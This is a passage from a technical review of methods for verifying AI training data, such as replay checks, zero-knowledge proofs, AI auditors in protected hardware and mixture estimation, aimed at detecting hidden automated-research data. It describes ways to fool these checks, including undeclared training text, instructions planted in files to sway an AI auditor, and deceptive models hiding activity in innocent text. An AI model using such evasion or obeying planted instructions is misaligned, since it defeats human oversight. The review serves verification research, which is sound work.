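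The prover therefore has to settle on the whole dataset before it can know the starting weights or the order of the data. It cannot tailor a passage to the weights the model will have when it trains on that passage, because changing the passage would change the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order.

Suppose the prover trains on a secret dataset and later declares a harmless one. The harmless dataset has a different seed, so it requires different starting weights and an unrelated order, and the real checkpoints match neither. To test the order, the verifier samples passages from a segment and counts how many show a bigger jump in memorization than the median passage in the whole dataset. About half would if the order were wrong, and clearly more than half should if it were right. The prover could keep altering the false dataset in the hope of a match, but it would have no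 better method than guessing.

Choi and colleagues argue for this defense informally but do not prove that it works. Their argument fails for some very simple models, which end up with the same weights whatever their starting weights. Baker and colleagues consider a random data order a powerful defense, but warn that a prover could also cheat through non-standard behavior in its training code, so a verifier would have to study the code as well.

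The prover can also cheat in a simpler way that the seed does not prevent, by training on all the declared data in the correct order and adding some extra text.

### Tests on small models

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved 18 checkpoints, so each segment covered about 490 million tokens. They then simulated several kinds of cheating.

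In one attack, the prover shows the start of an innocent run and then switches to the checkpoints of another model, whose early training stays secret. The weights jump at the switch, and the model no longer shows any memorization of the text it was supposedly trained on before. A more careful prover could smooth the jump by inserting checkpoints that blend the two models. In the experiment, the blended checkpoints had a smooth loss curve but failed the memorization test, because they had not been trained on the text declared for those segments.

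Training on undeclared text is the most relevant kind of cheating here, since a developer with something to hide would want to leave its research trajectories out of the transcript. Choi and colleagues enlarged the first, tenth or last segment either by 50% with web text or by 5% with code from GitHub. The code came to about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the whole run.

The memorization test did not detect the extra text. The model was still trained on all the declared text and fitted it as well as before, and a verifier cannot measure the memorization of text it does not know about. But the extra text made the weights move noticeably farther in the altered segment than in the neighboring ones. When the team retrained the segment on the declared text alone, the result was also farther from the declared checkpoint than honest repeats were from one another.

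A prover could hide the unusual movement by leaving out as much declared text as it adds. However, the memorization test detects omissions well. With a 1% sample, it could distinguish complete segments from ones missing 5% of their text.

The jump in memorization also appeared in published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of models whose exact data order is public. It became clearer as the models grew from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. This trend is encouraging for larger models, but a billion parameters is tiny by current standards.

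### Small, late and self-written data

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can miss a modest amount of extra text in a few segments. If the weights show no sign of the extra text, the verifier can detect it only by happening to retrain a segment that contains it. Suppose a run has 100 segments and the verifier retrains five at random. The verifier has a 97% chance of retraining at least one altered segment if the prover altered 50 of the 100, but only a 5% chance if the prover altered one.

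Data for research agents could easily be small enough to go undetected. The ML-AutoResearch trajectories total less than 560 million tokens. If a developer put them all into one of 18 segments in a run the size of Olmo 3's pretraining, they would make up less than 0.2% of that segment, compared with 5% in the GitHub test. They would reach 5% only if the developer had saved more than 500 checkpoints. A verifier worried about research data should therefore insist on frequent checkpoints, even though they take up a lot of storage.

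Such data also tends to come at the end of training, when memorization is weaker because each update changes the weights less. In the smallest Pythia model, the effect had almost vanished by the end, but it was still clear in the largest. Choi and colleagues suggest that a prover might also disguise extra training by secretly making its updates smaller than declared. They did not test whether this would spoil the training.

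On the other hand, checking a late stage takes little compute if the prover declares it. Fine-tuning accounted for about 2% of the K2 flagship's tokens, so a verifier could retrain that entire stage, rather than rely on samples, for roughly 2% of the original compute. The prover would compute a new seed for each dataset it added. This works only if the dataset has too many possible orders for the prover to try them all. The 17,000 trajectories in ML-AutoResearch should have enough possible orders, but a handful of carefully chosen examples might not.

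The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the prover cannot compute a seed from text the model has not yet written. Randomizing the data order is also only partly possible when a developer deliberately teaches subjects in a fixed sequence, as Baker and colleagues point out. For a research agent, the prover could at least commit to the agent's tasks and scoring scripts before training. The verifier would then know which tasks the model had practiced, but not whether the model had produced the recorded attempts.

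The verifier also needs hardware that can rerun segments of the original training, which may be very expensive if the prover used unusual or proprietary chips. The rerun does not have to reproduce the weights exactly.

Proof-of-training-data does not help with a model that the prover keeps secret. Choi and colleagues compare their protocol to New START treaty inspections of nuclear launchers, in which one country examines what the other has declared. They contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of uranium enrichment, which follows the process itself.

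### Better ways to replay training

Later work has tried to make replays use less compute and be harder to fool. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a company that pays another firm to fine-tune a model. The firm saves checkpoints at intervals and commits to them. A committee then replays a random selection of the intervals and compares gradients, which are the changes that the next step of training would make to the weights. Su and colleagues measured how much gradients differ between honest runs on ten types of chip, and they allow differences up to that amount plus a margin.

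The method was tested on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a smaller language model and two image models. In these tests, it detected every instance of four common kinds of cheating, including skipping data and tampering with it. For Qwen3, verification increased computation by 14.3%.

Their hardest test was an attacker who knew the rules and made small changes during training to alter particular answers while leaving general test scores almost unchanged. The attacker never succeeded against their method, but it beat both Choi and colleagues' memorization test and proof-of-learning's weight comparison in at least one setting each. A verifier should therefore not treat a pass on the low-compute tests as strong evidence that a capable opponent hasn't cheated.

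This method deters cheating partly through a deposit, some of which the firm loses if a replay exposes cheating. The deposit must be larger if cheating is worth more to the firm, and no realistic deposit would be large enough to deter a state that wants a secret automated researcher. The committee also sees the data it replays.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) log every update instead of saving occasional checkpoints. For each update, a program on the prover's machines records a short code for the data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after. The program also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. The prover cannot leave an update out of the log, because the fingerprint after each update has to match the fingerprint before the next. To cheat, the prover would have to log false data for an update and hope that the program did not replay it.

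Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests, the logging and replays increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. This method detected added text almost every time once there was enough of it for a meaningful poisoning attack, whereas the statistical test from 2023 rarely detected additions.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many updates it affects. If a false record fails only when the program replays it, the chance of catching at least one of k false records is:

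1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection is about 10% for 10 affected updates, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. If a developer used 4 million tokens per update, the ML-AutoResearch trajectories would fill at most 140 updates, which gives about a 75% chance of detection. Mixing the same trajectories thinly with ordinary text would affect more updates and raise that chance. A developer hiding them would do better to concentrate them, but Liu and Sharma tested only alterations spread evenly through the run.

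The practical version of their system also depends on software that runs under the prover's control. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code to make tampering difficult, and they assume the prover cannot forge or modify it. That assumption might be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, the main use they have in mind, but an intelligence agency would have far more resources for breaking the software.

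### Zero-knowledge proofs

Choi and colleagues' protocol requires the prover to show the verifier its data, weights and code. To protect these secrets, they suggest running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute verification*, hosted by MIRI, describes a similar plan. Equipment records a data center's network traffic, and the parties rerun random samples in isolated rooms. The plan's fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, if they improve enough.

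A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The prover starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the content of the data without disclosing it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as proving that a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset while revealing nothing else about the model or the dataset. The verifier can usually check a proof in seconds, but the prover may need an enormous amount of computing to make one.

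Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using arithmetic that AI chips are poorly suited to. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove a single update of an image model with only 10.1 million parameters.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) reached much larger language models by proving a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one update takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. At 249 seconds each, proving 1,000 updates in a row would take almost three days on one chip. A developer might tolerate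 this for a short fine-tuning run on research trajectories, but not for pretraining.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove how well a finished model predicts text chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the model before seeing the text, so it cannot tune the model to the test. From measurements of the main components, they calculate that the proof would take a total of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text. But the proof does not show what data the model learned from. If the model predicted research trajectories well, for example, the auditor still might not know whether it had trained on similar records or picked up the skill from ordinary code and papers.

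The most ambitious proposal is still only a design. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes how a developer could commit to its data, starting weights and intermediate results while pretraining a very large model. Devices on the network would record traffic between the machines so that the developer could not invent a run. The verifier would later choose random points in the run, and the developer would have to provide proofs only for those points.

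They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly from making the chips' calculations exactly repeatable. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving, at a useful scale, that the weight updates were calculated correctly. If that were impossible, they would have to rethink the protocol.

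| Method | Largest language model | Added cost | Hides the data from the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus retraining | No |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion, fine-tuning only | 14.3% more computing | No |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | Partly |
| *VeriLoRA* | 13 billion, added weights only | About 1,000 times as long per update | Yes |
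| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion, test score only | 131 seconds per test, plus a one-time commitment | Yes |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Not built; designed for 405 billion | 2–10%, estimated | Yes |

None of the working systems in the table has shown which data went into a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones. The design for large models does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only some of a model's weights for each token. Many of the strongest models use both.

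If the design worked, a developer could also prove a limit on the kind of data it used. Before training, it might commit to a maximum share of text that a public classifier flags as records of AI experiments. The verifier would pick passages at random, and the developer would prove the classifier's result for each one without revealing the text. Catching small sources would require a large sample, about 30,000 passages for a 95% chance of drawing even one from a source that makes up 0.01% of the data. The proof would also depend on how well the classifier could tell records of AI experiments from ordinary data science.

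## AI inspectors that read private training data

A cryptographic commitment fixes what a dataset contains, but an inspector still has to read the data and judge what it is. A human inspector might do this well but would remember some of the data afterward, and even a large team could read only a tiny part of several trillion tokens. An AI model could read far more, and its operators could then erase everything it retained.

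*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposed a general version of this idea. Two parties who want an answer based on private information usually need an intermediary they both trust, or a cryptographic protocol that limits what each one learns. The paper argues that a capable AI model could be the intermediary for problems that cryptography can't yet handle. The model would keep no memory between uses and would have strict limits on its inputs and outputs.

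### How Agentic Witnessing works

In April 2026, Antony Rowstron of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, published a protocol of this kind for auditing private files. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), the prover owns the files, the verifier wants to know something about them, and an AI auditor reads them on the verifier's behalf. The auditor runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose hardware encrypts the memory and stops the machine's owner from reading or changing it. The hardware also signs a statement identifying the running program, so both sides can check that it is the auditor whose published code they examined.

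An audit goes roughly like this:

1. The prover computes a hash of every file and signs the list. If a file later fails to match its hash, the auditor stops.
2. The verifier asks a broad question, and an AI agent on the verifier's side breaks it into true-or-false questions.
3. For each of these, the auditor lists, searches and reads files, up to a limit such as 50 requests.
4. The auditor answers true, false, unsure or error. A filter blocks any other output, and the verifier never learns the auditor's reasons.
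5. The prover and the auditor both sign a running record of their exchanges. The prover also gets a full account of the auditor's reasoning, which the verifier cannot decrypt.

An answer chosen from four options carries at most 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, or about ten characters of text. A hostile verifier could not copy a dataset or even a 256-bit encryption key in one session, although four sessions might be enough for the key. The limit also doesn't reflect how valuable each bit is. A competitor might pay a lot to learn whether a rival has given up on a particular training method, which is a single bit.

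### Accuracy and cost

Rowstron tested the system on code, not training data, using 21 public repositories that accompany computer science papers and treating their code as private. The verifier asked five questions about each repository. Two were fairly factual: whether the code implements the system in the paper, and whether there is good evidence that it produced the paper's results. The other three required more judgment: whether the code is complete and tested, whether it is production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography is correct.

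| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Factual questions, with the right paper | 37 of 42 answers were "yes"; Rowstron looked into the other five, which seemed correct |
| Factual questions, with a randomly chosen wrong paper | 42 of 42 answers were "no" |
| All questions, compared with a coding tool that had full access | The tool disputed 11 of 105 answers, all on questions of judgment |
| Questions of judgment, asked again with the wrong paper | 18 of 63 answers changed |

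Unrelated papers are easy to reject, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the auditor would do on harder cases. Better evidence is that the auditor noticed a small omission in Rowstron's own project, where the code did not yet have the limits on questions that a draft of the paper described. The coding tool's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both systems used Google's Gemini models and could share mistakes.

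The last row matters most for training data. Its three questions are about the code alone, so changing the paper should not have affected the answers, yet 29% of them changed. Rowstron thinks these were borderline cases and suggests asking for probabilities. An auditor might consistently answer a fairly factual question such as "does this file record an AI agent training a model and using the score to choose its next experiment?" "Did the developer collect this data to automate AI research?" requires more judgment than any question in the test.

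Auditing each repository took 20 to 85 minutes and 23 to 54 true-or-false questions. The auditor spent nearly all of that time waiting for the language model. Rowstron does not say what the audits cost. The test computer lacked the protected hardware, so Rowstron emulated it. The auditor sent what it read to a Gemini model over the internet, so Google would see some of the private files in a real audit done this way.

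Training sets are also much larger than the repositories, the biggest of which was about 26 megabytes. At four bytes per token, Olmo 3's pretraining data would be about 24 terabytes, or roughly a million times as much. An auditor could not browse through that and would have to search it or sample it. Random sampling is safer because the prover runs the search tool in Rowstron's protocol, and a dishonest prover could leave files out of the results. The auditor would notice only if it later opened a file that an earlier search should have found, which is unlikely among billions of documents.

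A prover can also plant instructions in the files telling the auditor to give a favorable answer. Rowstron does not think it is possible to hide such instructions from an auditor that has to read the files, and relies on deterrence because the prover must plant them before the audit starts and the signed record preserves the evidence. This might deter a company that a court could force to open its records, but a government could refuse to open its own. Training data makes the problem worse, because agent trajectories are full of instructions addressed to AI models. A dataset with no planted instructions could still contain millions of passages that look like an attack.

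### Protected hardware and its limits

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on real protected hardware, an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 chip, to answer questions about private text. The hardware alone did not keep the text private, because a model can repeat in its answer what it has read. They therefore trained the models to resist requests for private details, and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than 6 percentage points on general tests.

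The system also guards against two less obvious leaks. The owner of the machine can time an answer to estimate its length, so the model always produces the same number of tokens and the system discards the padding. The owner might also see which records the model opens, so the model reads every record in a fixed order, whatever the question.

Their database had only 1,000 passages, but reading a whole training set might be feasible. Reading a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so an inspector one-tenth the size of the trained model could read everything using roughly 3% of the training compute. But a small inspector would probably judge less well than a large one.

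A related prototype, *Attestable Audits* (2025), ran safety tests on Llama 3.1 in protected hardware while keeping both the model and the test questions confidential. All these systems require both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer. China would have little reason to trust American chips with its developers' training data, and an American verifier would worry that a Chinese owner could tamper with the chips in its own building.

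### A sealed room with three computers

In *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI assumes that rival states will never agree on a chip they both trust. The design instead has each side bring its own computer and compares the results:

1. Devices on the network cables compute hashes of all traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. The verifier receives the hashes, and the developer keeps the traffic.
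2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer has to bring the matching data to a sealed environment inside its own data center.
3. At least three computer systems there receive the same data. The developer trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each system repeats the sampled computation and compares the result with the record.
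4. AI inspectors judge whether the work followed the rules.
5. A result leaves the environment only if the systems agree. It normally contains little more than the hashes that the verifier asked about. If the inspectors find a violation, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

The verifier can re-examine old records years later with better software. This would help considerably in judging training data, because a developer who disguised its research records well enough to fool today's inspectors would also have to fool future ones.

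However, the devices only detect traffic that crosses the boundary. Monitoring a training run may require a boundary around the whole cluster. Text that a model writes during reinforcement learning might then stay inside, unless the rules also require the developer to record it.

Cankaya distinguishes questions with an exact answer, such as whether a model is on an approved list, from judgments about meaning, such as what kind of data went into a model. The design leaves three problems unsolved for the judgments about meaning:

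- **Robustness.** Inspectors have to resist planted instructions and other tricks while catching enough violations and raising few false alarms.
- **Precision.** It is unclear whether progress in AI will make classifiers more robust as quickly as it makes the monitored systems more capable.
- **Backdoors.** An AI system trained to deceive could hide forbidden activity inside innocent-looking text, and nobody knows whether random checks would deter this.

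Existing tools offer limited reassurance. Cankaya mentions Clio, which Anthropic uses to find patterns in how customers use its models while showing staff only summaries. Anthropic chose not to let Clio's findings trigger automatic enforcement, and a treaty inspection could have far more serious consequences than a suspended account.

The design is also stricter about leaks than Rowstron's protocol. The computers in the sealed environment handle model weights and training data, and Cankaya thinks leaking even a few bits could matter. By that standard, 80 bits per session is too many.

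### Proving a statistic about the data

A developer could reveal less by proving a single number about its training data. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) introduced the general idea, which they call property attestation, in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*. They had fairness rules in mind, so a typical property was the share of women in a set of census records.

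The researchers first tried to infer the share of women in the training data from the finished model. They trained many small models on data with known shares, then trained a classifier to recognize a required share from a model's weights. This worked perfectly when the data contained only women or no women, but poorly for shares in between. The team set the classifier to wrongly accept no more than 5% of the models that didn't meet the requirement. When the required share was 50%, and anything from 40% to 60% counted as correct, it accepted only 13% of the models that did.

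Cryptography gave exact answers. The developer split its data into two scrambled parts and sent them to two independent servers, which together could count the records without either server seeing them. The counting was quick, but proving that the model came from this data required repeating the training in scrambled form. That took 18 to 35 minutes and up to 1.4 terabytes of communication, even for networks with only a few small layers.

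Protected hardware is much faster. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used the same types of Intel and Nvidia chips as Duddu and He. Its software reads a dataset inside the protected environment and computes a statistic, and the hardware signs a statement that ties the result to a hash of the data. The researchers tested it on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, by computing how often words of each length occur. This took 339 minutes with the data in protected memory, including a few seconds for the attestation.

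Large training sets do not fit in memory, so they are kept on disk, where the machine's owner can tamper with them. The software therefore has to hash each record as it reads it, which raised the running time from 332 to 577 minutes, or about 2.5 milliseconds per record. At that rate, hashing 6 billion documents would take about 174 days on one processor core, or around four hours on a thousand cores, which a large developer could easily provide.

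Chantasantitam and colleagues also attested the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on the same books, which took about 6% longer than ordinary training. The signed statements can therefore link a statistic to a dataset and the dataset to a model, with far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. But the paper's security analysis leaves out physical attacks on the chips, and a state that owns the data center is best placed to carry one out.

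Word lengths would not reveal research trajectories, but Chantasantitam and colleagues designed the software so that others can add measurements, such as the share of text that a classifier flags as records of AI experiments.

### How many documents to open

Suppose that a fraction p of the documents in a dataset are research trajectories, and an inspector opens n documents at random. The chance that at least one is a research trajectory is:

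1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of documents that are research trajectories | Expected number in 5,000 random documents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.001% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

The number of documents the inspector has to open depends mostly on what share of the dataset is the kind it is looking for, and hardly at all on the dataset's total size, as long as the dataset is much larger than the sample. If that share is 0.001%, the inspector would have to open about 300,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding one.

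The inspector also has to recognize a trajectory when it appears. Suppose a classifier catches every research trajectory but wrongly flags 0.5% of other documents. If 0.1% of the documents are trajectories, a sample of 5,000 would produce about 5 correct flags and 25 false ones. A sample of the same size from a dataset with no trajectories would also produce about 25 flags, and chance would often move that number up or down by 5. A total of 30 flags would therefore be very weak evidence that the dataset contained any trajectories.

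A slower and more careful AI auditor could reread the flagged documents. Rowstron's auditor took one or two minutes per question, so 30 documents might take about an hour. If the auditor cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept all five correctly flagged trajectories, about one false alarm would remain. The 95% is a guess, and it assumes that the auditor and the classifier make different mistakes. If one mistakes a data-science trajectory for AI research, the other could well do the same.

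The auditor should report a total instead of a separate answer for each document. Thirty separate answers could reveal up to 60 bits, whereas a number from 0 to 30 reveals only about 5.

The error rate would also differ between datasets, since a collection with many data-science trajectories would produce more false alarms than one made up of news articles.

False alarms are a political problem as well as a statistical one. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical error as a deliberate violation. But if a developer that cheated could dismiss every real violation as an error, inspections would deter much less cheating. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how the developer must respond when the inspector flags a document. For example, the developer might reveal a little more about the document at each step until both sides agree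 on what it is.

### Why to sample by token

Choosing documents at random works badly when the important ones are few and very long. The software trajectories made for 801-30B averaged 91,000 tokens. Suppose research trajectories are equally long, other documents average 1,000 tokens, and research trajectories make up 1% of all tokens. A billion tokens would then contain about 110 research trajectories and 990,000 other documents, so the trajectories would be about 0.011% of the documents.

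The inspector can avoid this problem by numbering all the tokens, picking numbers at random, and opening the document that contains each chosen token. Longer documents are then proportionally more likely to be selected.

| | 5,000 random documents | Documents containing 5,000 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Expected true finds | 0.6 | 50 |
| Chance of at least one | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Expected false alarms, at 0.5% | 25 | 25 |
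| Text to read | About 5 million tokens | About 9.5 million tokens |

By reading about twice as much text, the inspector would find roughly 90 times as many trajectories. The total of 75 flags would be well above the 25 or so that a dataset without trajectories would produce. A developer could not evade detection just by cutting its trajectories into shorter pieces, because their share of the tokens would stay the same. But shorter pieces might be harder to recognize, so the inspector should be able to read the neighboring text.

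The inspector should draw the tokens from the recorded training order rather than from the stored files, so that a document the developer trained on four times counts four times.

Very small collections would still be easy to miss in a large run. If a developer mixed the ML-AutoResearch trajectories, at most 560 million tokens, into a run the size of Olmo 3's pretraining, an inspector who sampled 5,000 tokens at random would have at most a 38% chance of drawing any from those trajectories. The inspector would do much better by sampling each training stage separately. If the same 560 million tokens were in a 330-billion-token fine-tuning stage like the K2 flagship's, about eight of 5,000 tokens sampled from that stage would come from the trajectories.

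## LLMSurgeon: estimating the data mixture from the finished model

A developer that refuses to show its training data may still release the model or let outsiders use it. A model learns to write text like its training data, so its output carries some information about that data. A model trained mostly on code, for example, should write code more often than one trained mostly on novels. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's data mixture from its writing alone. An inspector could apply the method without seeing the data, the weights or any of the developer's records.

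### How the method works

The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a list of domains, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and collect public examples of each.
2. Train a small classifier on about 5,000 documents per domain. For any text, it gives the probability that the text belongs to each domain.
3. Run the classifier on other documents whose domains are known, and record its average mistakes in a table called the confusion matrix.
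4. Give the model short prompts that do not suggest a subject, and let it write.
5. Classify the generated text and average the results.
6. Find the mixture that best explains this average, given the classifier's known mistakes.

The last step solves a small optimization problem:

π̂ = the mixture π that minimizes ‖Cᵀπ − p̄‖², with no negative shares and a total of 1

Here p̄ is the average from step 5 and C is the confusion matrix. If the model's text had mixture π, the classifier's average output would be Cᵀπ. The method picks the π that brings Cᵀπ closest to p̄.

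The correction relies on an assumption called label shift. The model may write code more or less often than code appeared in its training data, but the code it writes has to resemble the code in that data. Otherwise, the classifier will make different mistakes on the generated text than the ones the confusion matrix corrects for.

Even a perfect correction recovers only what the model tends to write. Luo and colleagues use this as a stand-in for the training mixture and acknowledge that the two can differ.

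### Accuracy at three levels of detail

Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight models whose developers had published their data mixtures. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the truth:

overlap = 1 − ½ × Σ |true share − estimated share|

| Models | Number of domains | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 (two sizes) and OLMo-1B | 6 | 94–95% |
| Amber | 6 | 79% |
| Pythia (two sizes) and GPT-Neo | 17 | 62–66% |
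| StarCoder | 87 programming languages | 30% |

Accuracy falls as the domains become more alike. For StarCoder, a programming model, the estimated shares were 27% for Python and zero for Java, when the true shares were 9% and 13%. For the smaller LLaMA-1 model, the overlap fell from 95% to 42% when Luo and colleagues also tried to separate two web collections in the training data, Common Crawl and C4. The two contain much the same kind of text because C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl.

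This is a bad sign for detecting research automation, because records of AI experiments resemble records of ordinary data science much more closely than web pages resemble code.

The correction adds little at the coarsest level. For the smaller LLaMA-1 model, it raised the overlap from 93.4% with the classifier's uncorrected average to 95.1%.

The estimates also depend heavily on the prompts. For OLMo-1B, the overlap was 94% with neutral prompts but 23% with prompts about coding or in the style of an explanatory article. For Amber, it was 92% with conversational prompts and 79% with neutral ones. Luo and colleagues could see which prompts worked because they knew the true mixtures, but someone inspecting a model with a secret mixture would have to choose prompts without that knowledge.

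### What a high score can hide

Most general models learn mainly from web pages, so an overlap of 94% is less impressive than it sounds. Anyone who guessed that LLaMA-1's data was entirely web pages would score 82%.

Olmo 3 provides a fairer test, because Luo and colleagues settled every detail of the method on earlier models before trying it. The overlap was 86%, but the errors were very uneven:

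| Domain | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 76.88% | 75.37% |
| GitHub (code) | 7.06% | 12.38% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.31% |
| Books | 12.60% | 3.44% |
| arXiv | 0.82% | 0.09% |
| StackExchange | 2.60% | 0.40% |

The estimate for web pages is excellent, but nearly all the others are wrong by a large factor. Assuming that Olmo 3 had the same mixture as OLMo-1B, from the same institute, would have given an overlap of 88%, slightly better than the method's. That guess works because ordinary mixtures are similar. It would fail on an unusual mixture, which is what an inspector hopes to find, but the method may also be inaccurate there. Luo and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models on their own mixtures, and the overlap was 88% when most of the data was web pages and 50% when 70% of it was books.

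The arXiv estimates are especially discouraging for an inspector looking for machine-learning research. Papers made up 2.3% to 2.5% of the data for the LLaMA-1 models and OLMo-1B, but the method estimated 0.07% to 0.09%. It estimated 0.09% for both OLMo-1B and Olmo 3, although OLMo-1B's true share was nearly three times as large. An inspector could not have told from these estimates which developer used more papers.

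Errors in the other direction could lead to false accusations. Code made up 23% of Amber's data, but the method estimated 42%. If the developer had truthfully declared 23%, an inspector who trusted the estimate would have suspected it of hiding a large amount of code.

### A worked example

A small example with invented figures shows how the estimate for a minor source can go so wrong. Suppose a model's training data is 90% web pages, 8% code and 2% papers, and that the model writes in the same proportions. The classifier has this confusion matrix:

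| Actual domain | Classified as web | Classified as code | Classified as papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Papers | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

On average, the classifier will report this share of papers:

0.90 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.65 = 0.0416

That is about 4.2%, more than twice the true share, and most of it is misclassified web text. If the matrix is accurate, the correction removes this excess and returns exactly 2%.

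Now suppose the model's web text is slightly more formal than real web pages, so the classifier mistakes it for papers 5% of the time instead of 3%. The reported share of papers rises to about 6.0%. The inspector doesn't know the error rate has changed, so they correct with the original matrix.

| | Web | Code | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mixture | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Classifier's average, accurate matrix | 86.5% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
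| Corrected estimate, accurate matrix | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Classifier's average, formal web text | 84.7% | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Corrected estimate, formal web text | 87.2% | 7.9% | 4.9% |

The estimate for papers is now almost two and a half times its true value, yet the overlap is still 97%. A change of 2 percentage points in how the classifier labels web text has a large effect because there is 45 times as much web text as papers.

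If the model's web text were less formal than real web pages, and the classifier mistook it for papers only 1% of the time, the error would go the other way. The calculation would give papers a share slightly below zero, and because negative shares are not allowed, the method would report that the data contained no papers. Something like this may explain why the arXiv estimates were so close to zero, or the models may rarely write papers unless a prompt leads them to.

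The problem gets much worse for small sources. The ML-AutoResearch trajectories would make up about 0.01% of a run the size of Olmo 3's pretraining. To measure a share that small, an inspector would have to know the rate at which the classifier above mistakes the model's web text for the source, accurate to within 0.01 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 generated texts would also contain only about one text of that kind, even if the model wrote in exactly the proportions of its training data.

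### Domains that are not on the list

The method divides the training data among domains that the inspector chose in advance. It counts data from any other domain under the listed domains that the data most resembles. Research trajectories, which mix code, commands and discussion, would probably raise the estimates for code and web pages.

This may already have happened with Olmo 3. Its pretraining data has no separate source for books or StackExchange. The test's "true" shares for these two domains are close to the shares of academic PDFs and mathematical web pages in Olmo 3's data, so Luo and colleagues apparently counted the PDFs as books and the mathematics as StackExchange. A classifier trained on real books could easily mistake academic writing for encyclopedia articles, which might be why the estimate for Wikipedia was so high.

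An inspector looking for a particular kind of data can add it to the classifier as a domain. Luo and colleagues tested this by replacing part of a GPT-2 model's training data with text from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for studying offensive language, and adding a "toxic" domain to the classifier. When the true share was 5%, the estimate was 7.9%; at 10% it was 12.0%, and at 20% it was 22.7%.

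These are good results for a distinctive kind of text. An inspector could similarly train the classifier on examples of research trajectories, and might well detect them if they made up a tenth of a developer's training data. But each estimate was 2 to 3 percentage points too high. If the same error applied to a model trained on no toxic text, the method would estimate 2% or 3%, so an estimate that low would not show that a model had been trained on any.

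The prompts are another obstacle. A model that has learned from agent trajectories would normally write one when given a task and a set of tools, but may rarely do so after a neutral opening phrase. If an inspector instead prompted it with the start of a research task, the prompt would determine much of the output, and the frequency of trajectories would no longer indicate how common they were in the training data.

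### Models after post-training

Luo and colleagues warn that post-training may distort their estimates, because it changes what a model tends to write. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) presents evidence that reinforcement learning moves a model's output away from the patterns of its pretraining data. This matters because nearly all publicly available models have been through post-training.

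*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) makes the output of such models easy to compare. Kwon and Zou gave 16 of them 36 neutral prompts, such as "Let's break this down", and collected 256,000 texts. They left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks text as a conversation with a user. With the template, the models' output was often just a question about what the user wanted to discuss.

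OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Meta's Llama models leaned toward literature, at 9.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice questions. Without the true mixtures, nobody can tell how much of GPT-OSS's focus on technical subjects comes from its pretraining data and how much from later training on technical problems, so it would be a mistake to read these figures as data mixtures.

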